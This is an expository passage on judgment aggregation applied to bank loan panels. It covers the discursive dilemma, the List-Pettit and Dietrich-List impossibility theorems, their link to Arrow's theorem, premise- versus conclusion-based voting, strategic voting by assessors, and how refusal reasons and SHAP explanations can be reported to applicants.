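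The averaged ranking also describes 25 models, but the bank uses only one to decide. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a model differs from explaining what models of its kind usually learn, but they still recommend the average for decisions that affect customers. This seems wrong for a refusal letter, because the applicant is asking about the decision she received. The model that made it may have relied on debts for 11 points and on income for 4, even though the average ranks income first.

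The bank could avoid this by making its decisions with the average prediction of all 25 models. SHAP values are additive, so the average of the 25 sets of values for an applicant is exactly the SHAP explanation of the average prediction. The explanation would be true of the system in use and would change little after retraining, but every decision would require running all 25 models. Reporting correlated features together would require less computation. In the example, income and debts together account for 15 points in both models, although the bank would have to check that a joint reason is specific enough for the law.

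### The difference from Arrow's theorem

Caraker and colleagues looked for an interesting theorem that would cover both their result and Arrow's, and concluded that there is none. Arrow's theorem is deep because no rule can meet his conditions, even though the rule receives all the stakeholders' rankings at once and may combine them in any way. A stable ranking, in Caraker and colleagues' sense, cannot change in response to the models at all. It therefore cannot agree with two models that contradict each other, which they call a one-line observation. The more substantial parts of their work concern how often models disagree and what to do about it.

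Arrow's theorem also needs at least three alternatives, whereas two features are enough for the attribution result. Caraker and colleagues think Sen's theorem about personal rights may be a closer relative, with each model treated as having the final say over its own features. Their comparison with Chouldechova's result is more useful to a designer. In both cases, one person deciding alone would face the same conflict, and it eases when the facts change, whether these are the repayment rates of two groups or the importance of two features.

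The remedy works because SHAP values from models of the same kind share a unit. If the bank kept only the 25 rankings, Arrow's theorem would apply again, and a majority vote across those rankings could produce a cycle among three correlated features.

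## Keeping the reasons consistent with the decision

A panel that judges loan applications often has to agree on a decision and on the reasons for it, and the reasons must support the decision. Suppose the bank's policy is that a loan is due if the applicant's income is sufficient and her credit record is sound, and not otherwise. Three assessors accept this policy and study the same application:

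| | Income sufficient? | Record sound? | Loan due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each assessor's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. A majority accepts each of the two conditions for the loan, but a majority also refuses the loan. Kornhauser and Sager described this problem, the discursive dilemma, in 1986 for courts with several judges. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) finds earlier versions in work by Vacca (1922) and Guilbaud (1952).

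The dilemma arises because different majorities accept the two conditions. Anna and Ben accept the income, Anna and Carl accept the record, and only Anna accepts both. Three assessors can answer consistently in 64 ways, and 6 of these produce the dilemma. If all consistent answers were equally likely, this share would rise towards a quarter as panels grew. Real assessors read the same file, so they probably agree more often than this assumption implies.

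The conflict can be starker with three conditions. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so each claim has majority support, but all three vote against the device.

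The votes may be months apart. A panel might decide in January that part-time work can provide a sufficient income, and in June that a record with one missed payment is still sound. In September it might refuse a part-time worker with one missed payment. A majority could have supported each decision, but the bank's files would contradict each other.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem concerns rules that combine yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions. It needs at least two people and at least two basic propositions, such as "the income is sufficient" and "the record is sound", along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. The conditions are:

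- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of individual judgments, provided each person's own judgments are rational in the sense of the last condition.
- Anonymity: the result does not depend on who made which judgments.
- Systematicity: the result for a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.
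- Collective rationality: the group accepts each proposition or its negation (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts (deductive closure).

No aggregation rule satisfies them all, as the case of the three assessors shows. By anonymity and systematicity, whether the panel accepts a proposition can depend only on how many assessors accept it. Two accept "the income is sufficient", two accept "the record is sound" and two accept "the loan is not due", so the panel must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the loan is due. But then the income must be sufficient, which the panel has not accepted.

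The same argument works for any larger odd number of assessors, because we can add pairs of assessors in which one says yes to everything and the other says no to everything. With an even number, half the panel can think the loan is due and half can think it is not, so the rule must accept both claims or neither.

Systematicity is the easiest condition for a bank to question, because it combines independence with neutrality between propositions, and a bank has good reason to treat a decision differently from the reasons for it. But independence alone is restrictive. Suppose the panel uses the same rule to decide whether each of the three questions gets a "yes", and otherwise records a "no". Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, recount that the only consistent rules of this kind are constant ones and oligarchies, in which every member of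 a fixed group can veto a "yes".

If all three assessors hold vetoes, the panel rejects the applicant's income because of Carl and her record because of Ben. She would hear that she failed on both, although two of the three assessors thought she passed on each.

### How Arrow's theorem follows

List and Pettit's theorem resembles Arrow's but does not contain it, as *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) notes. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, found a more general theorem that does. They first translate rankings into yes-or-no judgments. The original cycle over the bank's three models becomes:

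| | Is A better than T? | Is T better than P? | Is P better than A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Association | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Judgments are now consistent if they fit a ranking without ties, and answering yes to all three propositions does not fit one. Dietrich and List prove that, if the propositions are closely enough connected, only a dictatorship always gives a complete and consistent result while satisfying unrestricted domain, independence and unanimity.

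The proof uses the connections in two ways. First, it needs a chain of inferences from any proposition to any other, with further propositions as premises at each step. For example, if everyone accepts that T is better than P, then "A is better than T" implies "A is better than P". A decisive group's power therefore spreads along the chain to every proposition, as it spread from pair to pair in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

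Second, there must be at least three propositions that cannot all be true, although any smaller selection of them can. The three questions in the table form such a set. (Some minimal contradictory set must also become consistent when one negates an even number of its members.) Dietrich and List use these conditions to show that, as with rankings, the members shared by any two decisive groups also form a decisive group. Somebody must then belong to every decisive group, and that person is the dictator.

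Models that people rank have all these connections, so Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows directly. If ties are allowed, the translation makes independence and unanimity slightly stronger than Arrow's versions, so the resulting theorem is slightly weaker than his.

The loan questions lack the first kind of connection. If the loan is not due, accepting the income means rejecting the record, so a "yes" to one question can lead to a "no" to another. No chain leads from a "no" back to a "yes", which is why a member of an oligarchy can block a loan without being able to grant one.

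The missing connection appears if the panel also votes on the policy. An assessor might think, for instance, that large savings make up for a poor record. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List show that chains then connect the questions in every direction, and the general theorem allows only dictatorship. A bank therefore has more ways to combine the assessors' judgments if it settles its lending policy before the panel applies it.

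### Three ways to restore consistency

The panel can derive its decision from votes on the reasons (premise-based voting), vote on the decision alone (conclusion-based voting), or adopt the consistent set of judgments nearest to those of its members (a distance-based rule). In the example, these lead to different letters:

| Method | Decision | What the bank can tell the applicant | Condition lost |
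|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Loan granted | Her income is sufficient and her record is sound | Systematicity |
| Conclusion-based | Loan refused | The panel has no agreed reason | Completeness |
| Distance-based | Three-way tie | Depends on how the bank breaks the tie | Systematicity |

Premise-based voting also violates independence. If Ben came to doubt the income as well as the record, he would still oppose the loan, and nobody else's views would have changed. But the income would no longer have majority support, so the panel would refuse the loan.

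The advantage of premise-based voting is that, with an odd number of assessors, every refusal rests on at least one condition that a majority thinks the applicant failed. However, the panel sometimes grants loans that most of its members would refuse. With three conditions, as in the safety device case, it can even grant a loan that all of them would refuse.

Someone also has to decide which judgments are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people can disagree about this. An assessor who is surer that the loan is a bad idea than that the credit record is sound could reason backwards that, because the income is sufficient and the loan should be refused, the record must be unsound. The applicant would then read that she was refused because of her credit record, although a majority had found nothing wrong with it.

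Dietrich and List cite a further argument for premise-based voting, which is that it is more likely to reach the correct decision if each assessor is right about each condition more often than not. This is too simple for a small panel. Suppose each of three assessors has a 70% chance of judging each condition correctly, independently of the others and of the other condition. The chances of approval are:

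| The applicant really meets | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 61% | 49% |
| One condition | 17% | 11% |
| Neither condition | 5% | 2% |

Premise-based voting is more likely to approve qualified applicants, while conclusion-based voting better protects the bank from bad loans. If applicants are split equally among those who meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, and neither, each method is right about 81% of the time. The case for premise-based voting is much stronger with large panels. It is then almost always right, while conclusion-based voting refuses nearly every qualified applicant, because each assessor has only a 49% chance of recognising that she meets both conditions.

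Conclusion-based voting gives up completeness by not asking about the reasons. A panel could instead keep all three questions and accept an answer only if a large enough majority supports it. List and Pettit report that, with k questions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For the three loan questions this means more than two-thirds, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous. In the example, the panel would not settle any of the three questions, including whether to refuse the loan.

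The usual measure for a distance-based rule is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two sets of judgments differ. The rule adds up the distances from a set of judgments to those of all the assessors. Anna's judgments differ from Ben's on two questions and from Carl's on two, a total of 4. Ben's and Carl's judgments each total 4 as well, and rejecting both conditions totals 5. Three sets therefore tie for the lowest total, and the bank could grant the loan, refuse it because of the record or refuse it because of the income. If it tossed a coin between the two refusals, the reason given to the applicant would depend on chance.

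Larger panels often avoid the tie. Suppose that, of seven assessors, two share Anna's view, three share Ben's and two share Carl's. Majorities accept the income by 5 to 2 and the record by 4 to 3, but oppose the loan by 5 to 2. Ben's view has the smallest total distance, 8, so the panel refuses the loan because of the record. Like Kemeny's rule for cycles, the method overrules the narrowest majority. It also violates independence. If the two assessors who share Carl's view accepted the income, the panel would declare the record sound and grant the loan, although nobody had changed their mind about the record.

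A panel can keep majority voting on every question if its members can line up so that, on each question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) gives this condition, which resembles single-peaked preferences. Anna, Ben and Carl cannot line up this way. If Carl doubted the record as well as the income, they could stand in the order Anna, Ben, Carl, and the majority would agree with Ben, who is in the middle, on every question. A panel that relies on this condition gives up unrestricted domain.

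### False reasons and false verdicts

Under premise-based voting, Ben can stop the loan by pretending to doubt the applicant's income, because only Anna would then accept the income. Carl can do the same by pretending to doubt the record. Neither can gain by lying under conclusion-based voting, because an honest "no" is already the best way to oppose the loan.

Dietrich and List show that the temptation to lie depends on what assessors care about. Those who care only about the reasons, perhaps because the answers will guide later cases, can never gain by lying under premise-based voting. Those who care only about the decision sometimes can. If everyone on the panel cares only about the decision and votes accordingly, the two methods lead to the same decision. Ben and Carl both vote against both conditions, so each condition fails by two votes to one and the panel refuses the loan.

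The two procedures may lead to the same decision but produce different letters. Conclusion-based voting gives the applicant no reason, while manipulated premise-based voting gives her two false ones, since a majority privately believes that her income is sufficient and a majority believes that her credit record is sound. She might spend a year trying to repair a record that most of the voters already considered sound.

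Conclusion-based voting is safe from misreporting only if assessors want the panel to reach the decision they believe is correct. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but does not want a committee to say so. Similarly, a loan officer who earns commission may vote for a loan she knows should be refused, and a prejudiced assessor may vote against a qualified applicant. Neither has to give a reason. Under premise-based voting, they would at least have to make a claim about the applicant's income or record that a colleague could check against the file.

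### Rules that are almost always consistent

Several results limit what a bank could gain by accepting a rule that contradicts itself once in a thousand cases. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues studied decisions structured like the loan example, in which a "yes" requires a "yes" to both of two underlying questions, and assumed that each assessor answers each of those two questions at random. They proved that any rule whose probability of being consistent is close enough to one must nearly always give the same result as a constant rule or an oligarchy. How close it must be does not depend on the number of assessors, whereas an earlier bound by Nehama weakened as the panel grew.

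Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, proves a similar theorem for sorting objects into categories when no category may stay empty. Suppose three managers each divide four loan files among review teams X, Y and Z, and every team must get at least one file:

| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Z | X | Y | Y |
| Manager 2 | X | Z | Y | Y |
| Manager 3 | X | X | Z | Y |
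| Majority | X | X | Y | Y |

Every manager assigns a file to team Z, but the majority vote leaves the team with none. Maniquet and Mongin had already shown that, with at least three categories and at least as many objects as categories, a rule that decides object by object, respects unanimity and never leaves a category empty must always copy one person's classification.

Filmus allows the rule to fail occasionally. He assumes that people's classifications are random and independent, that every permitted classification can occur and that no category is favoured. If the rule fails rarely enough, and does not name the same team nearly all the time for any file, the result almost always follows one person's classification. The labels may be exchanged, for instance so that team Y gets every file that person assigns to team X. As in the earlier result, adding people does not help. The theorem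 covers two or more categories and at least as many objects as categories, except for two objects and two categories.

The theorem's weak point is how rare "rarely enough" has to be. When there are as many files as teams, the permitted failure rate shrinks with the fourth power of the distance from copying one person, so halving that distance requires a failure rate 16 times smaller. With more files than teams, the failure rate in the proof shrinks so fast that it has no practical meaning. Filmus suspects that the true relationship is much milder, but has not proved it. So a rule that fails once in a hundred cases might still leave several people with real influence. But the theorem does show that a rule's failure rate can't approach zero while the rule stays well away from both constant answers and a dictator.

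The assumption of random, independent opinions also fits a real panel poorly. Assessors who have read the same file may contradict themselves as a group much less often than that assumption implies. The bank could use majority voting on every question and name a senior assessor to decide cases where the answers conflict. List and Pettit mention such limited authority as a realistic option. It gives up anonymity only in those cases.

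### Agreement without shared reasons

The panel may not need common reasons. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argues that participants in legal disputes often agree on a result while disagreeing about fundamental principles. When an abstract question divides them, they turn to something more specific. He thinks this promotes social stability and lets people with different values show each other respect.

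Stating a shared reason without the values behind it works well for many loan decisions. Suppose all three assessors refuse an applicant because her debt payments would take up 60% of her income. One wants to protect the bank's money, another wants to protect the applicant from a debt she cannot repay, and the third worries about the stability of the banking system. The refusal letter can state the 60% figure and leave out the assessors' differing concerns. A legal duty to give specific reasons for a refusal does not require the assessors to agree on why those reasons matter.

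The discursive dilemma is harder because Ben and Carl disagree about the specific reason. Dietrich and List use Sunstein's phrase for conclusion-based voting, in which all reasons stay private, but this stretches his idea. The people he describes agree on both the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it. Ben and Carl agree only on the result, so the bank has nothing to put in a letter that is supposed to state the panel's shared reason.

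They could follow Sunstein's account and look for something more specific. Ben may be worried about a missed payment last spring and Carl about irregular hours at work, and both may conclude that the monthly instalments are too high for someone in this position. With that shared reason, the bank could offer a smaller loan. But this requires a conversation, which no voting rule can replace, and the lending policy must allow the panel to consider the size of the instalments.

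If the assessors find no common ground, the bank can still report that one doubted the income and another doubted the record. Feature attributions could not replace this report, because they do not explain why Ben and Carl voted as they did. The bank would have to record each assessor's reasons along with the votes, but it would not have to merge those reasons. The letter would be true and useful to the applicant, because under conclusion-based voting, resolving either doubt would have won her a second vote and the loan.
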